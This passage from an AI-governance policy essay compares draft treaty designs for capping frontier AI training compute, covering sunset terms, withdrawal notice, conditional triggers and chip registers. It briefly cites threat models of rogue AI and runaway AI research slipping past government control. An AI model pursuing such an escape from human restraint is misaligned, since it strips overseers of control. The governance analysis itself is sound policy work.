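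Finke therefore recommends a fixed five-year period. During that time a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the cap. These would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions by the end of the period, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

Finke's model is the 1985 Vienna Convention, in which states promised to study damage to the ozone layer. Two years later, they agreed to binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses this order because AI develops much faster. The limits would start immediately, and states would agree later on the conditions for lifting them.

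A five-year term would reduce an application-focused state's risk of giving up frontier AI for good. But it would also let a state that wanted to race reject every proposed condition and wait for the term to run out. The draft by Scher and colleagues instead lasts indefinitely, with a review every three years, and China and the United States would both have to agree to loosen it.

Finke would also let a member withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest planned construction of a very large data centre takes 12 months, but a developer has completed one frontier facility in about four. With four months' notice, members could leave in time to stay ahead of that country. If no outsider could plausibly catch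 up, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to hand over or disable all its large clusters during its 12 months' notice, which would be ruinous for a state whose factories relied on them. Finke's version leaves a state much freer to change course but gives the other members less time to react. A state that kept 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP about two months after leaving, or six months after announcing its departure.

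### If the trigger fires too late

The main objection to conditional terms is that AI might pass a point of no return before anyone notices. Barnett argues that nobody knows how many scattered chips would be too many, can predict before training what a model will be able to do, or can tell whether it could start a runaway process of AI research. He lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates five as almost impossible to reverse. The five include better training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, which nobody can reliably withdraw.

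A conditional cap also weakens before its trigger is met, because better training methods let developers build more capable models under the same limit. The cap would therefore have to fall during that time, and few treaties contain a number that changes before it applies to anyone.

One reason to wait anyway is that, according to felipecalerof, a six-month pause long before the dangerous period would mostly delay that period. Better chips and methods would accumulate unused, so governments might even have less time when they needed it most. But felipecalerof accepts that a full pause could be right if there are no good early signs of danger, which is very close to the problem Barnett describes.

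The best reply to Barnett's objection is that the preparations he lists would shorten the time between the trigger and the limit. At METR's current rate, AI's time horizon would slightly more than double during the 120 days that the draft treaty allows for registering clusters. If governments also needed two years to develop and install monitoring tools, the horizon would grow about a hundredfold. If the register and the tools already existed and the limit could begin in 30 days, the horizon would grow by about a fifth.

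Preparation would also make the response less harsh, because governments without good verification tools might have to shut down data centres. IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on these tools.

China could reasonably hesitate for fear that a treaty register would help Washington enforce its export controls. IFP wants the United States to keep a register of American chips and says the register would support both verification and intelligence gathering. A promise to use the register only for the treaty would be hard to check, so Beijing might insist on revealing only totals until the trigger was met. That would give up some of the time saved.

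Preparation would not help if the trigger fired after somebody had already built the dangerous model. The trigger therefore has to fire early, which means accepting some false alarms. For the doubting state in the table, these would add fairly little to the total cost. If an earlier trigger raised the chance of the cap taking effect from 5% to 30%, but the state still saw only a 5% chance that frontier AI would become so powerful, its total cost would rise from 8 to 13, compared with 25 under an immediate cap. A false alarm would bring inspectors into its data centres unnecessarily, but wouldn't take away any frontier progress that the state thought worth having.
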